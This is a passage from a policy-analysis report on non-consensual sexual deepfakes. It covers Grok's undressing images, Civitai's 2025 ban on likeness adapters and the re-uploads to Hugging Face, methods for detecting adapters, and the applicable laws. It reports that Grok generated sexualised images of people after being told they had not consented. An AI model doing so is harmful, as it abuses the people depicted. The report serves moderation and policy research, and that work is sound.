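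The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed about 65 percent as sexualised, which implied a total of just over three million. Its count included men and children, and it treated underwear and swimwear as sexual. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the nonprofit estimated about 23,000 overall. With so few cases, chance alone could make that estimate about a fifth too high or too low.

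Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a separate analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexualised or undressing images an hour over one day. That would be about 160,000 a day, similar in scale to the reporters' lower estimate, which works out at 200,000.

These analysts classified what the pictures showed but could not check whether the people in them had consented. Some users surely asked for pictures of themselves or of invented characters. However, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the messages mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to someone else's post, so most of the photographs probably belonged to other people. The images included more than 350 public figures, a third of them politicians, but public figures appeared in only 6 percent of the images.

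X limited image generation on the account to paying subscribers on 8 January, and the number of pictures fell sharply. The share showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half of the images AI Forensics collected around the turn of the year to less than 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. Far fewer sexualised images were therefore already appearing in public by 15 January, when X announced its ban on pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The share may have fallen because engineers had already changed the system, as AI Forensics assumes, or because paying subscribers asked for different things.

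The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could generate pictures in private. After the announcement, nine journalists tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded ordinary photographs of themselves and told Grok that the person shown had not consented. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua's *Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people without their consent*. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Grok's website was still hosting such images, which disappeared after press inquiries.

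Every request to Grok went through xAI's computers, so the company could change the results for all users at once, and on X it did so within about two weeks. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that for copies people have already downloaded. But xAI's control only helped where the company chose to use it. It is also unknown how many users moved from the public account to the private app or to another tool.

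### When is a trained file still worth the trouble?

A single photograph doesn't show what a person looks like from the side or with a different expression, so the model has to fill in those details, and the results may vary from one picture to the next. An adapter trained on photographs from many angles should give a more consistent face across a series. Neither approach did better on the resemblance scores described earlier, but those scores measure resemblance to a photograph, and someone making a long series may care more about whether the pictures match each other.

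People can now make video from one picture as well, though adapters should have an even greater advantage in video than in still images, because the face has to stay the same through hundreds of frames. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who was commenting on sexual videos made from an ordinary photograph. The user wrote that anyone could turn an Instagram photograph into "fairly realistic" sexual clips in ten minutes. One comment is weak evidence about typical quality, but it shows that some people making these videos already consider a single photograph enough.

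Demand for likeness adapters seems to have continued until at least late 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 models elsewhere after Civitai banned them. Guides on 4chan were still linking to likeness adapters in the second half of 2025. Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 LoRAs on its site in 2024, but that figure covers every subject, including art styles and cartoon characters. This evidence predates the summer of 2026, when Bouchaud and Semenzin found free editing demos that needed no training, so it may overstate current demand.

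Someone who wants to keep their requests away from a company can run an open editing model at home too, so privacy gives them little reason to choose an adapter.

### Famous people and private people

An adapter is most useful when many people want pictures of the same person. Once one user has trained a file on an actress, everyone else can generate pictures of her without collecting photographs. The "Celebrity" files on Civitai averaged more than 400 downloads each. Deleting such a file hinders hundreds of people at once, although those who already have it can keep using it.

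A private person is usually targeted by someone who knows her, so few other people would use a file trained on her. A photograph and an editing tool are enough to make the images. Daffalla and colleagues cite a count by Wired and Indicator of publicly reported cases since 2023 in which people shared such images at schools, which covers 90 schools and more than 600 students. Adults face the same problem from partners and former partners. Kevin Butler, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026), sees "a strong link" between non-consensual intimate imagery and domestic violence.

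Older statistics seem to contradict this. Daffalla and colleagues also cite a report that 94 percent of the people in deepfake pornography worked in entertainment. Much of the disagreement probably comes from where researchers looked. Public galleries feature famous people because they draw an audience, while a log of editing requests also includes pictures that someone wanted for himself or for a group chat. Neither source shows whether famous or private people appear in more images overall, because someone can use one downloaded adapter to make thousands of images that no one counts.

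In the Hugging Face sample, a ready-made likeness file could plausibly have existed for the 3.6 percent of requests that showed a recognisable person, and for some minor celebrities whom the classifier missed. For nearly everyone else, there was probably no public file to remove. Some people do train adapters of private individuals, as the 4chan user claimed to have done with every girl they knew, but they can keep those files on their own computers, where a hosting platform would never see them. Any control on those files would have to be built into the base model or applied to the photographs.

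## What happened when hosting sites banned models of real people?

Public likeness adapters existed for people with an audience, such as actresses and streamers, and nearly all the ones researchers found were on Civitai. In May 2025, Civitai decided to remove all of them. This was a very good opportunity to test takedown, because most of the files were on one site, two research teams had counted them a few months earlier, and the deletions took only days.

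### A rule about pictures

Civitai's earlier rules on real people dealt with what visitors could see on the site. Users could not post a picture of a real person in a sexual or suggestive setting, and the policy gave examples of the clothing, poses and body parts that counted. The company wrote that everyone had a right to their own likeness, and it let people ask for the removal of theirs. But users could still publish a model that could make the forbidden pictures, which Hawkins and colleagues call a loophole. A model broke no rule if the sample pictures on its page were decent, and Civitai did not appear to take such models down on its own initiative. One uploader openly wrote that they had trained a model of an adult performer on explicit pictures and that its output tended to be explicit too.

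The rule would have suited a photo-sharing site, but Civitai distributed files for use elsewhere. This left what Wagner and Cetinic call a "significant blind spot", because removing an explicit sample picture did not make the adapter any less capable.

Civitai could enforce stricter rules when it had them. It banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models made for that purpose. The company also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and removing five to ten models a month. It was less successful at enforcing its ban on paid requests for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues report that some of these requests were still on the site when they wrote their 2026 paper, more than a year after the ban. Some may have been old listings that nobody had removed.

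### One month in 2025

On 23 April 2025, Civitai announced a first round of restrictions that left likeness adapters on the site. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the company banned several kinds of sexual and violent material, stopped users from earning money with content showing real people, and made that content harder to find.

In May, Civitai lost the ability to take card payments. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, the company announced a "pause" from Friday 23 May, after which users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships.

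The ban came on 22 May, the day before the cut-off. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) bans any model or image based on a real person, famous or private, even if the picture is innocent. This includes fan art of a film character with the face of the actor who played the part. Uploaders could still access their own files for "a short period of time" before the company removed them.

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual images, "at least temporarily". On a Telegram channel devoted to such images, users urged one another to save the models, and some complained that models were already gone, which 404 Media confirmed by searching for them. One prolific creator wrote that the removals "really affect me". These complaints show that some people making the images had relied on Civitai and had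 not kept copies of everything they wanted, but they are too few to show how large the effect was.

### Payments, laws and press coverage

Civitai wrote that it had to finish removing models of real people within the week to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". It had already lost its card processor, so the ban was meant to help it get a new one.

The company also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a United States law against publishing non-consensual intimate images that the president had signed that week. Neither law explains the deletions well. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the AI Act's synthetic media provisions concern marking and disclosure. Two months after Civitai's ban, the AI newsletter Transformer noted that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned distributing tools for making such images. The laws may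 still have mattered indirectly, since a payment company can drop a risky customer long before a court rules.

404 Media gives some of the credit to its own reporting, though it has an interest in that conclusion. Its earlier stories had led to changes. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how Civitai began to block prompts in its online image generator that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, though the filter still let through sexual images of other celebrities. OctoML, a computing supplier, ended its business with the site. But the likeness adapters stayed up for about a year and a half after 404 Media's November 2023 story on bounties, and Civitai removed them within days once its card payments were at risk. Press coverage may well have drawn the payment companies' attention, but their reasons don't appear to be public.

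A comparison between sites also suggests that pressure from payment companies led to the bans. Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, restricted models of celebrities in July 2025 and gave the same reason. Hugging Face faced much the same laws and plenty of critical coverage, but there is no sign that payment companies pressed it, and it announced no such ban. Three companies are too few to establish the cause, especially as they differ in other ways. Hugging Face, for example, serves businesses and researchers as well as hobbyists.

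If payment companies were the main cause, their pressure was effective, but it led to restrictions on more than models of real people. Civitai's April list included depictions of hypnosis and of guns pointed at people. Tensor.Art restricted pornographic models in general along with celebrity ones, although a model that draws invented adults does not reproduce anyone's likeness.

### Where the files went

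*Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), the press release for Hawkins and colleagues' study, was updated after the ban with a note welcoming the decision and stating that all 35,000 models in the study were expected to disappear from Civitai.

The number that Civitai actually deleted was probably higher. 404 Media puts it at no fewer than 50,000, based on a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic. That is well above the roughly 34,000 that each research team had counted around the turn of the year, but new uploads could account for most of the difference. If people had kept adding 2,400 files a month, as they did in December 2024, the total would have reached about 45,700 by 22 May:

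$$34{,}439 + 4.7 \times 2{,}400 \approx 45{,}700$$

Tensor.Art was an obvious place to take a banned file because it already had much of the same material. In *Monet*, a survey of image models that break or strain the rules of hosting sites, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 781 such models on Tensor.Art, 297 of them labeled with Civitai as their source. No one seems to have counted how many likeness adapters moved there after the ban. Tensor.Art soon imposed its own limits, "temporarily" restricting models, tools and posts related to pornography or real celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

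The movement to Hugging Face is better documented. Civitai users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord in early May, when the payment trouble became known, and sped up after the ban. By July the channel had hundreds of members, who were still finding and re-uploading deleted models. 404 Media checked names from the list of deleted models and found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. A narrower search by Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 there in December 2024. The pages for the re-uploaded files did not indicate whom they depicted, and people found them through an outside index.

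Civitai's grace period may have made this easier. A site that wants to delete files has to let legitimate owners recover their work, but many of these owners were people the ban targeted. The April warning had also given everyone else a month to download what they wanted.

### Fifteen percent of what?

Dividing the re-uploads by the number of "Celebrity" models in the earlier count gives

$$\frac{5{,}000}{34{,}439} \approx 0.145$$

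so roughly 15 percent of the files reappeared on one host within two months. With 404 Media's figure of 50,000 deletions, the share is 10 percent. It is tempting to conclude that the ban got rid of the other 85 or 90 percent, but the data don't support that.

The 5,000 are only the files that one reporter found on one site in July 2025. Others may have been on Tensor.Art, on smaller sites or in private chat groups. People had downloaded the "Celebrity" models almost 15 million times before the ban, and Civitai could not delete those copies. Nearly all of the models may have survived, since it takes only one person keeping a copy.

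The ban probably had more effect on availability. On Civitai, anyone could search for a name and find sample pictures, instructions and a download button. Strangers can't get a file that is only on somebody's hard drive, and only people who know about the index can find one stored on Hugging Face under an uninformative name. Someone with a passing urge to make pictures of a streamer might well give up, though a committed member of a forum would not.

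The percentage is an even weaker measure of use, because it counts an adapter that nobody wanted the same as one that thousands did. Downloads on Civitai were very uneven, with nearly a tenth going to the 100 most popular files. Archivists had good reason to save popular files first, so the surviving 15 percent might have met half of the demand or more, but the copies might also have almost never been downloaded. Hugging Face publishes download figures for many models, but no one seems to have compared them with Civitai's old figures.

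Takedowns also discourage people from making new likeness adapters. Civitai had given uploaders an audience, tips and a leaderboard, all of which ended for these adapters. An archive can preserve old adapters but gives people much less reason to train new ones, and the old ones become less useful as better base models come out that they don't work with. The loss of new adapters might be the ban's larger effect, but finding out would require counting new uploads across several sites.

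### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) named consent as a core value, including consent to how the platform's content represents people's identities. When Hawkins and colleagues studied the platform, its rules prohibited sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown, as well as "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", sexual or not. Read literally, the second rule covered every likeness adapter made without permission, which made the policy stricter than Civitai's.

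In July 2025, 404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. It quoted the ban on non-consensual sexual content but not the broader clause. The policy is now dated 10 April 2025, so the clause may have been removed in a revision that spring, or 404 Media may have interpreted the text differently. Wang and colleagues compared the policies of seven hosting sites in 2026 and still list all seven, including Hugging Face, as prohibiting or restricting models of real people.

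GitHub, where programmers share code, takes another approach. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects that are designed for making sexual images of people without their consent, or that encourage it. Moderators look at the context, such as how the maker has configured and marketed a project. The wording of these rules makes a practical difference for an adapter that depicts an actress and has only decent sample pictures on its page:

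| Site | What the rule forbids | Is the actress's adapter allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai before May 2025 | Sexual or suggestive pictures of real people | Yes |
| Civitai since May 2025 | Any model or picture based on a real person | No |
| Hugging Face | Sexual content made without explicit consent | Unclear |
| GitHub | Projects designed for or promoting such content | Depends on the context |

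Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (July 2025) found dozens of files on Hugging Face with explicit names that made their purpose clear. A few users appeared to have uploaded much of the collection. A Hugging Face spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of. She did not answer when asked whether the company looked for such files itself.

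Transformer then sent Hugging Face the addresses of the files it had reviewed. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed only some of them, and the uploaders still had their accounts. A brief further search found many more files from the same uploaders.

Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (June 2026) reported that Hugging Face had since removed more of the files from the first investigation, including one that sexualised a teenage-looking version of an actress. Most of the uploaders still had accounts, though some or all of their files were gone. But the site still hosted many similar adapters of famous women, and one user offered more than a dozen made to produce nude images of people in and around politics.

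Removing only the files that a journalist lists is a slow way to enforce a policy, because the next journalist has to start again. Acting against accounts might be faster. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files, from restricted models of all kinds, to 942 repositories (folders where users publish files) on Hugging Face. Only 424 accounts had uploaded them. About 80 percent of the repositories had no description or an empty one, which makes users less likely to notice and report them. Closing accounts has limits too, since two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files, and someone may have made the second copy in case the first was removed.

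### The rules in late 2026

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded no revision to Hugging Face's written policy up to its latest capture on 21 October 2026. The policy requires users to take precautions before they upload anything, to minimise the risk that others could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation material or material that promotes terrorism. This duty does not cover sexual images of adults, although others could use a likeness adapter to generate them.

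In September 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion and promised to keep it "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". A larger owner could pay for more moderators and has more to lose from a scandal, but it could also see openness as what it bought. So far the agreement has had no visible effect on the rules for likenesses, and removals in another area have stayed piecemeal. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face took down one language model marketed for cyberattacks in October but left up similar ones from the same creator.

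Civitai's ban still seems to be in force. Wang and colleagues, using data up to the end of May 2026, list Civitai among the sites that restrict likeness models. It is harder to tell how well Civitai enforces the ban. Their keyword searches found 935 likeness models across eight sites, but they give no separate figure for Civitai, and the searches would have missed files with discreet names. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026 for words that often accompany abusive models and found more than 29,000 results. They acknowledge that most of those words are also common in innocent descriptions, so the total is a poor measure of how many models depict real people.

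### No proper before-and-after study

No published study appears to compare uploads or downloads of likeness adapters before and after Civitai's ban. Ghosh and colleagues call for research into whether the policy changed behaviour or was merely symbolic. Several published figures could be mistaken for measures of the ban's effect.

Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring a ban's effect. They counted 451 new restricted models on Civitai in April 2025 and 446 in May, and concluded that the April policy change had little impact on new uploads. The comparison is almost meaningless for likeness adapters, because only 935 of the 23,947 models in the survey, about 4 percent, depicted real people. Most were sexual models of other kinds or copies of fictional characters. The ban also came late in May, after three weeks of that month's uploads. Figures for June and July, limited to models of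 real people, would have been far more informative.

The same survey describes a sudden migration from Civitai to an archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after the first restrictions. Nearly 80 percent of the restricted models that appeared on the archive that month arrived that day. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new policy influenced where developers chose to publish. But every restricted model they found on the archive was a copy from another site, so a few archivists running a bulk import could have caused the spike without any developer deciding to move. They have stronger evidence that the archive kept some models available after they disappeared from Civitai. Of the 8,318 restricted models on the archive, 997 fit that description. This figure, too, covers all kinds of models.

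*Beyond the Peak* (2025), written by a Civitai user, reports that people published 12 percent fewer generated images on the site in the first four days of July than in the same days of the preceding months. That is a very short period, and the count includes landscapes and cartoon characters. Card payments had also stopped in the meantime, which would have reduced activity even if every adapter for reproducing real people had stayed online. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), unlike *Beyond the Peak*, uses a comparison group, but it counts forum posts, which don't show whether anyone used an adapter.

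A better study is possible because Wagner and Cetinic's list identifies each deleted file by a digital fingerprint. A researcher could check every few months how many of these files are available on each host and how often people download them. Counting new adapters of real people would be harder, because their makers now have a reason to hide what the adapters depict.

### Satire, fan art and self-portraits

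Civitai's ban applies even to models made with the subject's consent. It removed an adapter that a woman had published of her own face, and any that performers had agreed to. 404 Media found two models of the Russian president among the re-uploads and noted that people might want to use them to mock or criticise him. Many countries give political caricature strong legal protection, but Civitai, a private company, removed some of the tools for making it because other private companies wanted it to.

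Defenders of the ban can cite Hawkins and colleagues, who found no sign of consent on the model pages they examined. None of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models depicted an individual politician, so satire was a small part of what people downloaded.

A second defence of the ban is that satirists can still train an adapter at home or edit a photograph. Abusers can do the same, so if the ban barely hinders satirists, it barely hinders abusers either. The case for the ban therefore depends on how many more people used these files for abuse than for satire. The download figures suggest that the difference was large, although they don't measure how people used the files.

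A narrower rule could exempt politicians, but people make sexual images of politicians too, as the adapters that Transformer found in 2026 show. A rule like GitHub's could allow caricature and ban files made for nude images, but it would also bring back Civitai's old loophole, because an uploader could present any adapter as satire.

Verified consent would help with self-portraits and licensed performers. Civitai said in its announcement that it was working with industry partners on standards for this, which might allow some likeness models to return. Whether such a scheme ever opened is unclear. It would be of little use to satirists, because few politicians would agree to be mocked.

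## Can a site recognise a likeness adapter before publishing it?

Civitai can enforce its ban on models of real people only against files that someone recognises as such. The site has two chances to recognise them: when a user uploads a finished adapter, and when a user trains or runs one on the site's own computers.

A site can recognise a likeness adapter more reliably when it runs the training than when a user uploads the finished file. An uploaded adapter contains only numbers and comes with whatever description the uploader chose to write, but a training service has the photographs. Software can easily check whether the same face appears in most of them, and the site can refuse the job before any adapter exists. Users trained about 1,200 LoRAs a day on Civitai in 2024, so this check would cover many adapters. It would miss those trained at home, which the site sees only if someone uploads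 them.

### Names, tags and pictures

The simplest check compares a file's name, tags and description with a list of known people. It catches uploaders who label their file so that strangers can find it, but a ban gives them a reason to stop labelling it. Many records lacked detail even before the ban. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collected the records of 100,200 LoRAs on Civitai and found that most listed no trigger word, the word in a prompt that calls up the subject. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), examined 63,288 adapters from a large hosting platform. Only 21 percent came with detailed training records, and uploaders can falsify those.

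A site can also run face recognition on the preview pictures, but the uploader picks those too. The site learns more by loading the adapter, generating its own samples and comparing the faces with photographs of known people. Innocent prompts are enough, so the site doesn't have to make a sexual picture of anyone.

The difficulty is finding a prompt that makes the adapter generate the person's face. Yuan and colleagues tried this on 50 adapters, each of which they had trained on one celebrity. Their simplest method used automatic captions of the celebrity's photographs as prompts and ran an image classifier on the results. It produced no false positives but recognised only 6 percent of the celebrities, for an overall accuracy of 53 percent, where guessing would get 50. A slow automated search for better prompts raised accuracy to 75 percent. Some of the remaining error came from the classifier,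 which worked better on real photographs than on generated ones. A dedicated face-recognition network might do better, but only if the prompt produces the face.

### Fingerprints of known files

A file's hash is a short string computed from its contents, and two different files almost never share one. A site can therefore store the hashes of everything it has removed and reject any exact copy. According to Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, Civitai reported in July 2024 that it does this for images and models that broke its child-safety rules.

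The same method would work for likeness adapters. A host such as Hugging Face could check new uploads against the hashes in Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted Civitai models, without knowing whom any of them depicts. This would require almost no resources and produce hardly any false matches. But it would find only exact copies, so it would miss a newly trained adapter of the same person, which would have a different hash.

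Civitai reported blocking 400 uploads of child-abuse models, which is the best evidence that active screening catches some files. Thorn's *Safety by Design One Year of Progress* counts hundreds of such models removed across all the companies in its voluntary scheme. These are the companies' own figures, and nobody knows how many models got through. Civitai also removed five to ten models a month that had presumably been on the site for a while. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, says that Civitai must still rely on users or outsiders to discover harmful models. That could be true despite the 400 blocked uploads if most of them were known files or openly labelled ones.

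A ban on child-abuse models is also simpler to apply than a ban on likenesses, because nobody's consent could make such a model acceptable.

### Reading the weights

The adapter's numbers contain information that the uploader can't simply leave out, because without it the adapter wouldn't work. The correction $BA$ that an adapter makes to one matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$BA = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

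Each $v_k$ is an input pattern that triggers one part of the correction, $u_k$ is what that part adds to the output, and $\sigma_k$ is that part's strength. The parts run from strongest to weakest, so $u_1$ is the main thing the adapter adds.

*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced a method called weights2weights, which treats whole adapters as points in space. Its researchers trained about 65,000 adapters, each on pictures of one synthetic person, and wrote each adapter as a list of 100,000 numbers. They kept the 1,000 directions in which the adapters varied most, then looked for a flat boundary that separated, for example, adapters of men from adapters of women. Moving an adapter $\theta$ at right angles to that boundary gives a new one:

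$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \theta + a\,n$$

Here $n$ is the direction and $a$ the distance. The new adapter drew much the same person with that one trait changed. For narrow eyes, faces before and after the edit had a similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.52 when the researchers asked for narrow eyes in the prompt. Changing the weights changed the face as predicted, which is good evidence that facial traits are arranged in an orderly way in the weights. But the aim was to edit faces, and all the adapters came from one recipe and one base model. A hosting site can't expect its uploads to be that uniform.

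*Learning on LoRAs* (2024) turned to prediction, with 3,900 adapters that each depicted one celebrity. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, later compared several ways of predicting facial traits from adapters trained on celebrity photographs. They scored each by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A plain neural network that read the raw numbers scored 0.516. It did so badly because many different files describe the same adapter. For any invertible matrix $G$,

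$$(BG)(G^{-1}A) = BA$$

so two files can look unrelated and still draw the same face. Han and colleagues first converted each adapter into the sum of parts above, which removes nearly all of this ambiguity, and scored 0.896. The network from *Learning on LoRAs*, which has the ambiguity built into its design, scored 0.895.

Africa and colleagues read only $u_1$ from each matrix, which requires no graphics card and generates no images. Their detector scored 0.976 on 957 adapters of seven kinds of subject, including birds, textures and human faces. A second detector scored 0.993 at distinguishing adapters of children, youths and adults, and raised no confident false alarms on 627 adapters of unrelated subjects.

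These numbers would probably be lower on real uploads. The first detector averaged 76 percent accuracy across the subjects when it had to name the right one out of seven. A bird detector scored 0.957 when trained on adapters from two photo collections, but only 0.77 or 0.85 when trained on one and tested on the other. Real uploads come from thousands of people with different habits. An older method from *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024), designed to find adapters by artistic style, scored only 0.673 when Africa and colleagues tried it on some of their adapters. Uploads also differ in rank, a problem that *Adapters as Data* (2026) tackles by mapping adapters of different ranks into a shared representation. Africa and colleagues found two moderately effective ways to evade their detector and withheld the details.

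A more basic problem is that a screen like this could show that a likeness adapter draws a young woman, but not whether she is a real person. The detector in the age test worked even though the faces were computer-generated.

### Tests on files from Civitai

Researchers have tested the methods that read only an adapter's weights mainly on adapters they trained themselves. Other methods also run the base model, and several of those have been tested on real uploads.

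Yuan and colleagues start with a question about one person. They take about ten photographs of her, add static, and measure how well the model guesses the static with the adapter ($W'$) and without it ($W$):

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{W'}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{W}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The method reuses the training loss as a test. If the adapter lowers the loss much more on her photographs than on other people's, it has probably learned her face. At the noisier steps, where the caption matters most, the method switches off the adapter's changes to the layers that process the caption, because the site doesn't know the right caption. On 174 celebrity adapters from Civitai, the method was right 94 percent of the time.

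The method works well for handling a complaint. A woman who suspects that an anonymous file depicts her can supply ten photographs and get a fairly reliable answer. It is much less useful for checking an upload against a long list of people. The precision and recall reported for the celebrity test imply a false positive rate of about 5 percent. If that rate held, a site that checked one upload against the 8,243 people whom Wagner and Cetinic identified would get more than 400 false matches. The check would also take about five days at the 54 seconds per person that Yuan and colleagues report.

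Suriyakumar and colleagues use a method that needs no photographs. They feed static to the model with the adapter switched on and record the activity inside the network, without generating a picture. This matters for child-abuse models, because generating a test image would be a crime in many places. They tested about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai, along with 126 specialised for child abuse, which they accessed through authorised organisations. The method caught all 126, and its highest false-alarm rate was 4.21 percent, for Flux adapters. But the samples were small. One base model had only 18 abuse adapters, and a method that missed 15 percent on average would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty. The method also recognises a kind of content, and the researchers did not test whether it can recognise identities.

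The newest of these methods comes closest to what a likeness ban requires, because it can start without a name or photograph. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*. The method searches for words that align with the adapter's strongest input patterns $v_k$, then generates images from a shortlist of prompts with and without the adapter. It selects the prompt whose adapter images are consistent with each other and unlike the base model's, and shows those images to a reviewer. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it reached 98 percent accuracy, compared with 95 percent for Yuan and colleagues' method, which was given the concept to look for.

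Of the 164 adapters in the full study, 48 came from public platforms, and most of the adapters depicting real people were the researchers' own. The study covered two older families of Stable Diffusion but not Flux, for which likeness adapters made up a much larger share of the popular files on Civitai. Qiu and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not prove a file is safe. If the program finds a face, a reviewer still has to identify the person.

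### What 95 percent accuracy means

Most of these tests used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but a hosting site's uploads aren't evenly split. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site gets 10,000 uploads and its screen correctly classifies 95 percent of adapters of real people and 95 percent of all others. If 15 percent of the uploads depict real people, roughly the share on Civitai before the ban, there are 1,500 to find among 8,500 others.

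| Uploads depicting real people | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (15 percent) | 1,425 | 75 | 425 | 77 percent |
| 100 (1 percent) | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16 percent |

In the first case, 425 of the 1,850 flagged files, nearly a quarter, are not likeness adapters. Reviewing every flagged file for two minutes would take about 62 hours, which is manageable for a company. Automatic deletion, however, would remove those 425 adapters for dragons, watercolours and invented characters.

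The second row shows what happens if a ban works and most people stop uploading likenesses. The screen is as accurate as before, but five out of six alarms are false. Reviewers who mostly see false alarms may start to approve files without checking them carefully. A site would therefore do better to run the quick checks first and use the less certain ones only on files that already look suspicious.

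### Consent needs a different kind of proof

A face match can show, at best, who is in the pictures, but not whether that person agreed, because licensed and abusive adapters are technically the same.

For a private person, who isn't on any list of known faces, the match fails earlier because the site has no photograph to compare with. The site could fix this only by collecting photographs of everyone's face, which would be a serious intrusion and would create a valuable database that could be stolen.

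Consent verification avoids that by putting the burden on the uploader. The site would reject any adapter of a realistic person unless the person depicted took part in the upload. She would prove her identity, take a live picture of herself for the site to compare with the adapter's output, and state what uses she allows. The site could store her permission with the file's hash. It would need her face only for that one comparison, and it would not have to identify anyone who had refused. The requester on Civitai who said that his sample pictures showed his wife would have needed her to take part.

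The live check is easiest to trust when the uploader is also the subject. It is weaker for couples, since a violent partner can force someone to sit in front of a camera. Withdrawing permission later does not remove copies that others have downloaded. Uploaders could still claim that a real woman is an invented character. The site could ask for the training pictures, but those can be faked too.

### Watermarks that survive fine-tuning

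A developer can also try to make a model's pictures traceable after someone has changed the model by adding a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect but people can't see. Ordinary fine-tuning may erase the watermark. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) cites SleeperMark, a method for embedding watermarks that persist after fine-tuning.

If the mark appears in every picture, an investigator could link an abusive image to its base model, even when the maker had added a likeness adapter. If the mark appears only in response to a secret cue, an investigator can use it to identify a model they can run, such as one behind a commercial service, but not the model behind a picture found online. Both kinds of mark identify only the base model, which perhaps millions of people have downloaded. Tracing one user would require a different mark in each copy and a record of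 who received it.

Developers can't add a watermark to base models already in circulation. A watermark also doesn't stop anyone from making a picture or sharing it with the victim's classmates.

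## What does the law require of people who make, host or build these models?

Where no law requires it, hosting sites can choose whether to screen uploads, ask for proof of consent or take anything down. Most laws on sexual deepfakes regulate pictures, either by punishing people who publish them or by making websites remove them. A likeness adapter contains only matrices, so it can remain legal to train, publish and download even in a country that outlaws every abusive image it produces.

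In 2026, lawmakers began to regulate the tools as well, but the new rules mostly describe apps and other finished systems. A file of model weights on its own doesn't fit that description well.

### Making a picture

For sexual images of adults, the main federal law in the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), covers only publishing an image or threatening to, not making one and keeping it. Older laws on child abuse material apply to images of children.

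In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by making it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Both offences took effect in early 2026. A request can be a crime even if nobody fulfils it, which matters because the 4chan users who asked for pictures almost never got any.

Neither offence clearly covers a likeness adapter. Someone who trains one on holiday photographs has not created an intimate image, unless they also generate a sexual picture to test it. Asking for an adapter is not the same as asking for an intimate image.

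The European Union's Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027. Bouchaud and Semenzin summarise the offence as producing or altering the material and then making it available to the public, so making an image without showing it to anyone is not an offence under the directive. The directive doesn't cover adapters, because it concerns material that appears to show a person in explicit sexual activities.

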